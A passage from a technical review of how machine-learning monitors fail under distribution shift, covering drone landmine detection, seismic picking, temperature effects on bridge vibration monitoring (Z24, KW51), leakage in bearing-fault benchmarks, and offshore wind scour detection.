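*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) used 33,771 images of dummy PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines. The team trained 35 versions of nine kinds of object detector on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. Their main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most mines with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

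All 35 detectors did worse in the United States, but some dropped far more than others. Five sizes of YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, fell from an average of 87.5% to 42.9%. RF-DETR-Large, a slower transformer detector, fell only from 88.0% to 79.9%, though it still missed about a third of the American mines.

The American images also differ in slope, camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the dummy mines. About 81% of them contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian test images. This higher prevalence probably inflates the American scores, because fewer empty images mean fewer chances for a false alarm.

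*Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin, 2026), a Binghamton University study, found a large loss of performance within one country. The researchers trained one version of YOLOv11 only on images of the mine and empty ground, and another that also learned from COCO, a public collection of labelled images of everyday objects. They placed mines around the university's Nature Preserve to vary the surroundings, angle and light (Binghamton University, 2026). A Red Sky Alliance summary, *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, lists the surroundings as bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter, and reports more than 5,800 images.

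For the out-of-sample test, the team collected images at new locations with different cameras, using the inert mine from training and painted 3D-printed replicas that cost about a dollar each in plastic. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the scores of both versions.

| Training data | Precision, original images | Precision, new images | Recall, original images | Recall, new images |
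|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines only | 57% | 74% | 93% | 24% |
| Mines and everyday objects | 94% | 80% | 85% | 14% |

Recall fell sharply, while precision stayed fairly high and rose for one version. This pattern would be expected if the unfamiliar images lowered the model's scores for most mines below the alarm threshold, leaving only the clearest cases above it. A lower threshold might then recover some of the missed mines but also cause more false alarms.

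The new images changed the background, light, camera and, for the replicas, the object itself, so the results do not show which change lowered performance. The model found the replicas at least as easily as the real inert mine, so the replicas were not the main problem. Rock-Torcivia reports that Karwandyar and colleagues suspect imperfect paint, or the Cyrillic letter cut into the inert mine to mark it as a training device. The letter is a weak explanation for this result, because a model that had learned to look for it should have done better on the inert mine than on replicas without it.

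Low recall matters less for a first survey, which only has to establish whether an area contains mines. If a drone passes over ten mines and has a 24% chance of finding each one, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.76¹⁰). With a 14% chance per mine, this falls to about 78%. These figures assume that misses are independent. In a field with unfamiliar grass, the model may miss all ten for the same reason, and surveyors could then treat a mined field as safe.

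### Labels that differ between places

Some apparent failures of transfer come from differences in labeling. Münchmeyer and colleagues found that networks trained on NEIC's picks placed P waves too early on GEOFON recordings, while networks trained on GEOFON placed them too late on NEIC's. Analysts at the two agencies evidently judge the start of a wave differently. This is concept shift caused entirely by human judgment, since the two agencies would label the same recording differently.

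In a cruder example from the landmine data, the original Italian labels used 0 for the butterfly mine and 1 for the other type, while the American labels used the reverse. YOLOv8 models trained and tested with the original labels scored an average of 10.1% on the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues swapped the American labels to match the Italian ones and rescored the same predictions, the average rose to 35.0%. The label mismatch, not the American terrain, had therefore caused part of the drop. Results on the corrected dataset confirm that the rest was real.

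A network can also learn from its labels a pattern that exists in only one dataset. In the NEIC recordings, the arrival always falls at the same position in a 60-second trace. EQTransformer takes the whole trace as input, so it learned this position and scored extremely well on NEIC. It did worse than other networks with the same training when the arrival could fall anywhere.

Changes of region are especially a problem in volcano monitoring. Observatories sort volcanic signals into types such as long-period events, volcano-tectonic earthquakes, tremor and explosions. According to Thorossian, these types overlap and depend on local conventions, and observers often relabel earlier events during an eruptive crisis. A classifier moved from one volcano to another may therefore score low because it misclassifies the signals or because the second observatory defines the types differently. Thorossian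 recommends holding out whole volcanoes for testing and accepting labels that spread an event over several types. A fair comparison would also require one group of analysts to label signals from both volcanoes.

### Which differences predicted failure

Inputs outside the training range were the clearest predictor of failure. Networks trained on nearby earthquakes failed on slow waves from distant ones, much as the laboratory detectors trained on quartz performed poorly on glass beads, which produce different frequencies. For detecting nearby earthquakes, moving from Italy to California or Switzerland mattered much less. Geographic distance was also a poor predictor for landmine detection, where new locations and cameras around one university cut recall by more than two-thirds.

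Accuracy in the training region did not predict accuracy in other regions. The six networks trained on Antakya classified 95.6% to 95.9% of pixels correctly there, but their scores in Lahaina ranged from 0.45 to 0.73. The best landmine detector in Italy was a small YOLOv12 with an mAP of 90.8%, but most YOLO versions scored below about 53% in the United States. Larger versions of a detector were not reliably more robust.

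Variety in the training data helped more than quantity. Networks trained on the Italian earthquake dataset transferred best on average, although the southern Californian one contains more picks. Münchmeyer and colleagues credit Italy's complex geology, which produces earthquakes both in the shallow crust and where one plate sinks under another. The Italian dataset also has about 21 recordings of each earthquake, so a network trains on waves that took many different paths from the same source.

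Before moving a model, an operator can check for some of these differences without labels, by measuring the main frequency of the signals, the distance to the sources and the size of a mine in the image. A difference in labelling habits is harder to find, because it appears only when analysts from both regions mark the same recordings.

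## Season and weather in structural monitoring

Conditions change with the weather even when a monitoring system stays on one bridge. Vibration monitoring compares a bridge's current movements with those recorded when it was undamaged. If the recordings came from a mild autumn, the first hard frost will produce readings unlike any of them, and the change can be mistaken for damage or hide it.

### From vibration to alarm

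Traffic and wind keep every bridge vibrating slightly, which engineers call ambient vibration. Accelerometers on the deck record it, and software identifies the natural frequencies, at which the structure vibrates most readily. Each frequency belongs to a mode, a pattern of movement such as vertical bending or twisting. Engineers use readings from the undamaged structure as a baseline, calculate the normal range of the frequencies and set an alarm for anything outside it.

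Many systems follow several frequencies at once and combine them into one score, the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current frequencies and μ is the list of their baseline averages. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each frequency varies in the baseline and how the frequencies vary together. With a single frequency, d is the number of standard deviations between its current value and its baseline average.

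The simplest vibrating object is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its natural frequency, and the effect of small changes, are

f = (1/2π) · √(k/m)

Δf/f ≈ ½ (Δk/k − Δm/m)

A crack that removes 10% of a bridge's stiffness lowers its natural frequency by about 5%. Adding 10% more mass, such as 40 tonnes of traffic spread along a 400-tonne bridge, lowers it by about the same amount, so a drop in frequency alone is not enough to tell a crack from added mass.

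Weather affects a structure mainly by changing its stiffness. *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* attributes this to temperature, which changes the stiffness of the material itself, and to frozen soil, which holds the supports more firmly. The effects can be opposite for different modes of the same structure. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) compared surveys from a summer and a winter more than 20 °C apart. One sideways mode rose from about 4 Hz in winter to 5 Hz in summer, which by the formula means 56% more stiffness. The highest modes were slightly stiffer in winter, and a lengthwise mode disappeared when the deck expanded in the heat.

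The effect of temperature on a structure's vibration frequencies can also reverse at the freezing point. *Ambient vibrations of age-old masonry towers* (2019) reports that the frequencies of towers in Lucca, Italy, rose with temperature in mild weather, but during a cold spell in February 2018 they rose as the temperature fell further below zero.

### The Z24 experiment

The Z24 was a concrete road bridge over the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich, with a main span of 30 metres. It dated from 1963 and had no known structural problems, but was due for demolition in 1998 because a new railway needed a longer side span. A European research project monitored the bridge for almost a year and then damaged it in stages.

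Peeters and De Roeck (2001) monitored a bridge while the air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C. Using data from the healthy bridge, they fitted models that predicted each of its natural frequencies from temperature. They treated a measured frequency outside a model's confidence interval as a sign of some other cause, possibly damage.

*A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning* (Impraimakis and Palkanoglou, 2025) lists 17 stages in the damage tests. Three were reference measurements. In the other 14, the team lowered a pier by up to 95 mm, tilted a foundation, chipped away up to 24 square metres of concrete, simulated a landslide and formed hinges in the concrete. The team then broke the anchors and cut some of the tendons, the steel cables that keep the concrete in compression.

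Engineers measured the vibrations on the night after each stage. Most of the shaking came from air pressure waves produced by traffic passing underneath. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) gives six frequencies for each stage. The table shows three of the stages, with the change from the starting value in brackets.

| Mode | Before damage (Hz) | Pier lowered 95 mm (Hz) | After the last tendon cuts (Hz) |
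|---|---|---|---|
| 1, vertical bending | 3.88 | 3.69 (−4.9%) | 3.83 (−1.3%) |
| 2, sideways bending | 5.02 | 4.92 (−2.0%) | 4.72 (−6.0%) |
| 3, bending and twisting | 9.83 | 9.25 (−5.9%) | 9.72 (−1.1%) |
| 4, bending and twisting | 10.28 | 9.68 (−5.8%) | 10.18 (−1.0%) |
| 5, vertical bending | 12.70 | 12.12 (−4.6%) | 11.71 (−7.8%) |
| 6, vertical bending | 13.48 | 13.05 (−3.2%) | 13.18 (−2.2%) |

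*On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) and *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) reanalysed the data and put the effect of damage on the frequencies at about 7% and the effect of temperature at about 30%. A 30% seasonal swing in the first mode's frequency would be about 1.2 Hz. That is about 6 times the 0.19 Hz it lost when the pier was at its lowest, and more than 20 times the 0.05 Hz it had lost by the end of the tests.

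Frost causes much of the variation in the bridge's natural frequencies. Above freezing, the first natural frequency falls roughly in a straight line as the bridge warms, but below 0 °C it rises much more steeply as the bridge cools. If frost raised a frequency by 20% and damage lowered it by 7%, the reading would still be about 12% above normal (1.20 × 0.93 = 1.12), and a system that only looked for drops would miss the damage.

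Some serious damage hardly changes how a bridge vibrates, whatever the weather. No mode's natural frequency changed by more than 0.7% between the stage before the tendon cuts and the last cut, although the tendons are essential to the bridge's strength. Brincker and colleagues point out that vibration depends on stiffness, not strength.

The team carried out all the damage tests within a short period when the temperature changed little, and Brincker and colleagues treated the effect of temperature as negligible. The stable temperature makes the damage figures easier to interpret, but it also means that the dataset has no readings from the damaged bridge in frost. A model trained to separate healthy from damaged readings could therefore succeed partly by recognising the weather during the tests.

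If a model's only input is vibration frequency, the seasons cause concept shift, because the same frequency can be normal on a hot day and a warning sign on a cold one. Adding temperature as an input makes the shift much closer to covariate shift, as adding wind and background readings would for the hypothetical leak detector.

### Regression on temperature

The most direct correction fits a curve to the healthy bridge's frequencies at different temperatures, subtracts the predicted frequency from each new reading and monitors the remainder. With a straight line, the remainder is

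r = f − (a + bT)

where T is the temperature and a and b come from the baseline. A line fitted only to readings above freezing would predict too low a frequency in a frost, so r would jump and raise a false alarm. A very flexible curve has a different problem, because it can bend in any direction where it has no data.

A large structure warms and cools slowly, so its temperature can differ from that of the air. The steel in a bridge may be colder on a spring morning than on an autumn evening, even when the air is 5 °C both times.

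Even within the recorded range, subtracting the average effect may not be enough. In *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 50-metre concrete bridge in Hamburg, using six strain sensors, which measure how much the concrete stretches. Over a month in early 2024, the team placed three bags of sand at mid-span, one every ten days, totalling 2,160 kg, to simulate damage.

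The researchers compared three corrections, all trained on readings from July 2023 to February 2024. The first subtracted the average effect of temperature. The second removed the largest pattern of variation that the sensors shared. Neither detected the bags at any of four alarm settings. The third, called the conditional method, also accounted for temperature's effect on the scatter of the readings and the correlations between sensors. It raised an alarm in 64% to 100% of the loaded hours, depending on the setting.

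A likely reason for the failures is that a limit wide enough for the most scattered readings also allowed the small shift caused by the bags. The conditional method, however, gave false alarms in October at around 10 °C, a temperature with few training readings. The published false-alarm percentages also imply a total of about 5,400 hours, roughly the length of the training period, so they reflect performance in familiar weather better than in new weather.

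Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) also studied this bridge in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, correcting readings taken every ten minutes for two temperatures and humidity. They set the alarm limit so that 0.1% of training readings exceeded it. At that rate, the roughly 2,900 readings from the 20 days between the end of training and the first bag should have produced about 3 alarms. A model that added the separate effects of temperature and humidity produced 13. A more flexible model, in which the effect of one could depend on the other, produced 65 and also detected fewer of the loaded readings.

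Neumann and colleagues suggest that those weeks had combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data. Each additional weather variable makes such combinations more likely, even when every variable stays within its own recorded range.

Neither analysis includes a period after the bags came off. If the alarms stopped then, that would help rule out the change of season as a cause.

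### Removing what the sensors share

The shared-pattern correction that failed in Hamburg is one of a group of methods that need no temperature measurements. They rely on temperature moving many readings together. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the readings vary most, and the engineer discards the first one or more of these directions. Cointegration looks for a combination of readings that stays steady while each reading drifts. For example, if two frequencies always rise and fall by the same percentage, the difference between their percentage changes stays near zero through the seasons.

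Correcting for weather can also hide damage that moves the readings together. The Z24 bridge gives an example, assuming for simplicity that temperature changes the frequencies of modes 3, 4 and 5 by equal percentages. When the pier sank by 95 mm, the frequency of mode 3 fell by 5.9% and that of mode 4 by 5.8%. A system that tracked only the difference, 0.1 percentage points, would have missed the damage. After the last tendon cuts, mode 5 had fallen by 7.8% and mode 4 by 1.0%, and the difference of 6.8 points would have been easy to detect.

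An engineer has to discard enough shared variation to remove the effects of weather from the signal without also removing evidence of damage. The engineer has to choose this amount without knowing what future damage will look like.

Jian, Stoura and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability*, train a neural network to separate signs of damage from the effects of changing conditions. It splits each vibration recording into two sets of numbers, one meant to describe the structure and the other everything else. During training, the network receives pairs of recordings from a baseline period and learns to give both recordings in a pair the same structural numbers. It needs no temperature readings or damage labels, and it performed well on a full-scale bridge and a gearbox. The structure may already be damaged when the baseline period begins, provided the damage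 does not change during it. But the network can only learn to ignore conditions that occur in the baseline period, so if that period had no frost, the first frost could still look like structural change.

Another option is to monitor a quantity that weather hardly affects. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* (2023) describes a year of hourly measurements on a steel railway bridge with 80 optical strain sensors. Temperature clearly shifted most natural frequencies, especially in frost. The strain mode shapes, which describe how stretching is distributed along the bridge in each vibration mode, were mostly insensitive to temperature. This approach needs a dense grid of sensors.

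### The KW51 railway bridge

KW51, a 115-metre steel arch bridge near Leuven, Belgium, has a public record of its frequencies from monitoring between October 2018 and January 2020. Engineers strengthened the bridge between May and September 2019 to correct a construction error, so the record covers the periods before and after a real structural change.

A railway bridge's natural frequencies are higher and much more scattered in cold weather, partly because the ballast under the tracks stiffens when it freezes. Standard corrections therefore produced clusters of false alarms in cold spells at one such bridge. Neumann and colleagues applied their newer methods to the same bridge, with only four months of training data because some temperature and humidity readings were missing. The winter false alarms largely disappeared, and the methods still detected when the bridge was strengthened. A random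 forest raised the first alarm one to three days before the other methods, but with a lower alarm limit it also gave a small cluster of false alarms in late January 2019.

Kamali, Ceravolo and Marzani (2026), in *Data-Informed Finite Element Modeling of Thermal Effects in Bridges*, built a computer model of the KW51 bridge whose stiffness depends on the previous 24 hours of temperature, to account for slow warming and cooling. The model reproduced six measured frequencies with average errors below 0.43%. Separately, they used the measured data to calculate the Mahalanobis distance of two frequencies from the baseline. All the readings taken after the bridge was strengthened exceeded the alarm limit, as did 1.88% of 800 test readings from before. At one reading an hour, that rate would give a false alarm about every two days.

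This check did not subtract the effect of temperature, so it mainly shows that strengthening changed the two frequencies far more than the weather did. The average distance rose from about 1 to more than 10. Early damage would probably cause a much smaller change. The 800 test readings came from the same months as the training readings, which made the test easier than predicting readings from a later winter.

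The timing of the strengthening work limits what KW51 can show about seasons. The baseline runs from October to mid-May, while the work took place mostly in summer. Alarms during the work could therefore come partly from summer heat that is missing from the baseline. Readings from October 2019 onwards are better evidence, because the baseline covers the same time of year.

Because the KW51 bridge had no real damage, Qiu, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on simulated damage in *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning*. They assumed that damage was the main cause of large changes in frequency, and represented the environment partly through artificial noise. Random noise represents seasonal effects poorly, because a season shifts many readings in the same direction for weeks. The team says that a fuller treatment would need several months to years of monitoring.

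### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses data from the new setting, often unlabelled, to bring it into line with the training data. In structural monitoring, the two settings may be summer and winter on one bridge, two different bridges, or a simulation and a real structure. The method looks for a transformation φ of the readings x after which a given value means the same thing in both settings:

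P_train(y | φ(x)) = P_use(y | φ(x))

Without labels from the new setting, nobody can check whether a transformed reading φ(x) means the same thing in both settings. Most methods make the overall distributions of φ(x) as similar as possible and assume that its meaning will then match too. Statistical alignment minimises a measure of distance between the two distributions. Adversarial alignment trains one network to identify which setting a reading came from and another to transform the readings so that the first network fails.

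Suppose half the training readings come from a damaged bridge and half from a healthy one, while the new winter readings all come from a healthy bridge. Forcing the two distributions to match would push about half of the winter readings onto the damaged group. Alignment could also hide real damage if a crack opened over the winter, by removing the crack's effect as though it were seasonal.

*Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies of vibration-based monitoring and concludes that domain adaptation has significantly improved how well models carry over to new conditions. But the studies often neglect uncertainty, and they use different datasets, scores and test procedures, which makes the methods hard to compare. Many address one narrow case, such as temperature compensation or transfer between two structures.

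*Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (Poole, Dervilis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for newly monitored bridges, which usually have data only from their healthy state. The method starts with a classifier transferred from another bridge. It requests an inspection when a new reading would be especially informative, and uses the result to correct the alignment between the two bridges' data. The timing of the request matters because an inspector can establish only the bridge's present condition. Poole and colleagues tested the method on three laboratory-scale bridges with supports in different places, with several damage states and with conditions varied in an environmental chamber.

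Combining transfer with selected inspections reduced the number of labels needed to train a good classifier. Poole and colleagues warn that if the transferred model is confident but mistaken about some kind of reading, it may never trigger the inspection that would correct the error. The experiment was also easier than field use because the researchers could produce each damage state when they needed it. On a real bridge, inspections may find only healthy conditions for decades, which helps to reduce false alarms but gives little information about missed damage.

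### How long a baseline must be

Alarms based on a one-season baseline are reliable only in similar weather. The baseline needs at least one full year of data, without large gaps, to cover the ordinary cycle of heat and frost.

An unusual year is harder to cover. Suppose a baseline includes N winters, the system then runs for M more, and the climate is stable. The coldest of all N + M winters is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it comes after the baseline is

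M / (N + M)

| Baseline | Chance that the next winter sets a new record | Chance of a new record within ten winters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 91% |
| 2 years | 33% | 83% |
| 5 years | 17% | 67% |
| 10 years | 9% | 50% |

The same calculation applies to hot summers, although a warming climate makes record heat more likely than the table suggests and record cold less likely. Breaking a record by half a degree may do no harm, but the first frost after a frost-free baseline is more serious because the relation between frequency and temperature changes at the freezing point.

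Waiting ten years for a complete baseline is impractical, and the structure would change in the meantime. Zuerbes and colleagues analysed four years of data from a bridge built in Luxembourg in 2006, and list both normal ageing and temperature as influences on its frequencies. Concrete slowly shrinks and deforms under load even when undamaged. A long baseline can also include slow damage, which then looks normal.

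An operator can start with a one-year baseline and have the system separately report any reading taken in weather that the baseline does not cover. During a record frost, the system would not use vibration to assess the bridge for damage, so an inspector would have to check it. If the inspector found no damage, the operator could add the frost readings to the baseline.

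## Change of machine, component or sensor

A bridge keeps the same beams for decades, so a monitor can compare new measurements with old ones from the same structure. But when a maintenance crew replaces a worn part in a machine, the fault detector receives vibrations from a component that is not in its training data. Research on rolling bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction, provides good measurements of how much this change reduces the detector's performance and how easily a badly designed test can hide the loss.

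### How a damaged bearing vibrates

A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that sits in the housing, and balls that roll between them along tracks called races. If a race has a pit, each ball that crosses it gives the machine a small knock. The number of knocks per second depends on the position of the pit:

f_outer = (n/2) · f_shaft · (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

f_inner = (n/2) · f_shaft · (1 + (d/D) cos φ)

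Here n is the number of balls, f_shaft the shaft's turns per second, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ the angle at which the load passes through the balls. In a hypothetical bearing with eight balls, d/D = 0.24 and φ = 0, on a shaft turning 25 times a second, a pit in the outer race causes 76 knocks a second and a pit in the inner race causes 124.

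Each knock from a damaged bearing makes the surrounding metal ring at much higher frequencies, which depend on the housing, the sensor's mounting and the individual bearing. An envelope spectrum measures how often this ringing swells and fades, which gives the knocking rate. The knocking rate depends on geometry and speed, so it should carry over to another machine, but the character of the ringing may not. A neural network trained on raw vibrations can learn either.

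### Seeded damage and real damage

The most widely used benchmark for bearing faults comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. According to Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, experimenters used electrical discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks, to make pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm across in the inner race, the outer race or a ball. They put bearings at both ends of a motor, with an accelerometer at each end, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. The collection contains only one pair of healthy bearings.

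Paderborn University in Germany built a test rig with an electric motor, a torque-measuring shaft, a bearing module, a flywheel and a load motor. According to the university's *Data Sets and Download*, the experiments covered 6 healthy and 26 damaged bearings under four operating conditions, with 20 four-second recordings for each combination. The experimenters damaged 12 of the bearings artificially. *A comprehensive review on convolutional neural network in machine fault diagnosis* (2020) lists their methods as electrical discharge machining, drilling and hand engraving.

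The other 14 damaged bearings came from accelerated lifetime tests. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) attributes their defects to ageing and gradual loss of lubrication. The damage includes fatigue pitting and dents, sometimes in several places or spread along a race, whereas a drilled hole is a single defect of known size. This damage is closer to factory wear, but it still occurred on a test rig.

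Papers sometimes describe artificial damage as real. *Overcoming Negative Transfer by Online Selection* (2024) treats artificial and real damage in the Paderborn data as separate settings, yet describes the CWRU faults, which were made by spark erosion, as real damage.

Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016) introduced the Paderborn data in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* and found that accuracy differed between models trained on artificial damage and models trained on real damage. Vieira and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of a large shift between the two kinds of damage, with models trained on artificial damage performing poorly on real damage. They therefore left the artificially damaged bearings out of their own Paderborn experiments.

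### Splitting recordings by segment, condition or bearing

Researchers often cut each recording into short segments and divide these at random between the training and test sets. A model may then be trained on the third second of a recording and tested on the fourth. Other researchers split the recordings by operating condition, for example by training at low loads and testing at a high one. The same physical bearings still appear in both sets, so this split does not test how well a model works on bearings it has not seen.

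Both methods can cause data leakage. If bearing 14 has an inner-race fault and the model has learned to recognise bearing 14, it can give the right answer without having learned what an inner-race fault looks like. To prevent this, Vieira and colleagues recommend a bearing-wise split, which puts all recordings of each bearing in either the training set or the test set.

Such splits are rare. Vieira and colleagues cite one review that found designs open to this bias in 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data, and another that found rigorous splits in only 6 of 55 bearing papers from 2020 to 2024. They also examined 18 papers from 2025, ten drawn at random from suitable papers in one leading journal and eight from elsewhere. Of the 18, eight split the data at random, nine split by condition and one did not explain its split. All but one reported scores above 97%.

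The CWRU data are hard to split properly because the same two healthy bearings appear in many recordings. Vieira and colleagues trained on the healthy bearing at one end of the motor and tested on the one at the other end. This avoids overlap between the training and test sets but leaves only one healthy bearing in each.

### A test that beats the theoretical maximum

Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 48 simulated bearings, half healthy and half faulty. Each sample had three features that carried information about the fault, averaging 0 in healthy bearings and 1.5 in faulty ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features served as fingerprints, each marking one bearing with a value of 8 and carrying no information about faults in general.

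The best possible classifier for a new bearing averages the three useful features. Averaging reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the best threshold lies halfway between the two groups, at 0.75. This is 1.3 standard deviations from either average, so the highest achievable accuracy is

Φ(1.5 · √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test samples came from bearings that were also in the training set, both classifiers in the experiment exceeded this limit.

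Leakage also reversed the ranking of the classifiers. In the leaked test, logistic regression, which can give a weight to every fingerprint, did better than a small decision tree with a maximum depth of three. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training set contained at least four bearings.

### The same model on old and new bearings

In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% under stricter splits, which reserved some bearings for the test. But this left fewer bearings for training, so part of the fall could have come from a less varied training set. Vieira and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network once and applying it to different test sets.

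They did this with the CWRU and Paderborn data and with a University of Ottawa dataset in which 20 bearings progress from healthy to weakly and then strongly damaged. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the fault types, for networks that took the frequency content of the vibrations as input.

| Dataset | New bearings | Familiar bearings in a new condition | Unused part of a training recording |
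|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CWRU | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the CWRU bearing dataset, each network trained on three recordings, one per fault type, all at the same load. It diagnosed the same three bearings almost perfectly at the other loads but did only somewhat better than guessing on bearings with pits of a different size. On the Paderborn dataset, testing on repeat recordings of the same bearings under the same conditions gave a perfect score.

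The Ottawa figure for familiar bearings rose less for at least two reasons. The new condition was stronger damage rather than a different load, and only part of the test set came from familiar bearings. Ottawa's bearings were also recorded in both healthy and damaged states, so recognising a bearing is not enough to tell whether it is faulty. In most laboratory collections it is enough, because each bearing is recorded in only one state.

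Testing a model on the same bearings it was trained on would be reasonable if it were going to monitor those bearings. But maintenance crews usually replace a bearing once it has a confirmed fault, so labelled fault data from a bearing tend to arrive when the model no longer needs to monitor it.

### More recordings or more bearings

In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned several kinds of model, always splitting the data by bearing. The best model for the Ottawa data reached an average AUROC of 0.93, and the best for the Paderborn data reached 0.80. The Paderborn training sets had 880 recordings and the Ottawa ones only 36, but they came from similar numbers of bearings, 11 and 12. Each Paderborn bearing was recorded 20 times under each of four conditions, which added very little variety.

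The team also varied the number of training bearings directly. On the Ottawa data it trained on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type and adjusted the training time so that each model processed the same number of samples. Scores rose with the number of bearings, and the other datasets showed the same trend. Vieira and colleagues call the number of distinct training bearings a decisive factor. However, the largest training sets left the fewest bearings for testing, so the scores from those sets are the least certain.

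Without leakage, deep learning lost some of its advantage. A random forest with features such as vibration strength at the expected knocking rates scored 0.85 on CWRU, against 0.75 for the best network, and 0.81 against 0.77 on data from Hanoi University of Science and Technology. Deep learning scored higher on Ottawa and Paderborn, where the best network used the envelope spectrum.

An AUROC of 0.80 can still mean many false positives. With the threshold set to catch 90% of faults, the Paderborn network gave false positives on 24% of samples without an inner-race fault and 60% of those without an outer-race fault. These figures are averages over random divisions of the bearings, and the results varied widely, with some divisions producing AUROCs near 0.5.

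Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy on real bearing damage in the Paderborn dataset, with the data split by bearing, and a few later studies reported similarly strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### From one test rig to another

Training and testing on different rigs removes this kind of leakage, but many papers on "cross-domain" diagnosis train and test on the same rig. In *Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the CWRU domains are three pit sizes. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) defines domains as operating conditions. A different pit size at least means a different damaged bearing, but the same bearing may be used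 at several loads.

The train-test split can differ even within one paper. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tests whether language models can combine their own diagnosis with that of a specialist model. The specialist models for Paderborn and XJTU-SY, a Chinese run-to-failure dataset, never train on the bearing they diagnose. For CWRU, Kim holds out one recording file at a time, which can leave other recordings of the same bearing in the training set.

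*YOTOnet* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between rigs more directly, using five public datasets (CWRU, MFPT, XJTU, HUST and Ottawa). Training used one to four of the datasets and testing used the rest, giving 30 combinations. The only task was to tell inner-race from outer-race faults. The average F1 score rose from 0.53 with one training dataset to 0.61 with two, 0.64 with three and 0.71 with four.

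Guessing would score roughly 0.5 on this task, so a network trained on one dataset had learned little that carried over to the others. The rise in score with more training datasets is encouraging, but the 30 test sets were not equally hard. A network trained on one dataset was tested on the other four together, while a network trained on four was tested only on the fifth. The results averaged for four training datasets also varied widely.

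| Held-out dataset | YOTOnet's F1 score |
|---|---|
| MFPT | 0.99 |
| Ottawa | 0.91 |
| XJTU | 0.75 |
| HUST | 0.58 |
| CWRU | 0.30 |

The CWRU score is worse than guessing, so the network must have confused the two faults systematically. Prevalence shift may have contributed, since inner-race faults make up about 69% of the samples in the other four datasets but only 32% in CWRU. Prevalence shift cannot be the whole explanation, because XJTU has the opposite mismatch and the network scored 0.75 there. In a second set of experiments in the same paper, the full network scored 0.36 on CWRU and 0.64 on HUST. These scores differ from those in the first set of experiments by about 0.05, which is more than the gain from adding a third training dataset.

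After fine-tuning on 256 labelled samples from the target data, the average rose to 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not state whether these samples came from different bearings than the test samples. If they came from the same bearings, the network could have scored this well by recognising them, since the CWRU experiment by Vieira and colleagues shows how a network could score nearly 100% that way. A convincing repeat would fine-tune on some bearings and test on others from the same rig.

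None of these studies reports how well a bearing model trained on a test rig detects faults on machines in industrial service. MFPT's *Fault Data Sets* includes three real-world faults alongside its rig recordings, but YOTOnet's paper reports only one score for MFPT as a whole. Kim uses data from a commercial metal-etching machine, but only to test whether wrong advice changes a language model's diagnosis, and describes the whole study as a test in controlled settings. The task of telling two faults apart also does not test the decision a plant must make most often, whether a bearing is faulty at all.

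### One turbine per wind farm

Wind farms raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their turbines stand in different soils and water depths. Waves and currents can wash away the seabed around a turbine's foundation, a process called scour. The foundation then holds the tower less firmly, and the tower's vibrations change. Inspecting every foundation is expensive, so an operator would like to train a model on a few turbines and use it on the rest.

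Abdelhak, Prendergast and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Framework for Scour Detection Across Multiple Offshore Wind Farms*, simulated three farms of 11 turbines each, in dense, medium-dense and loose sand. They trained a network on one turbine from each farm, in a healthy state and with 1 metre of scour, using the frequency content of a single accelerometer's signal. They used adversarial alignment to make the features from the three turbines hard to tell apart.

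Transfer between turbines is hard because a change of turbine can shift the simulated readings as much as scour does, or more. The researchers measured the distance between sets of readings with maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. At Farm 1, three metres of scour moved the readings of the turbine in the shallowest water by 0.52. The healthy readings of that turbine and the one in the deepest water were also 0.52 apart. The healthy readings of the shallowest-water turbines in Farms 1 and 3 were 1.15 apart, while 9 metres of scour moved the Farm 3 turbine's readings by only 0.93.

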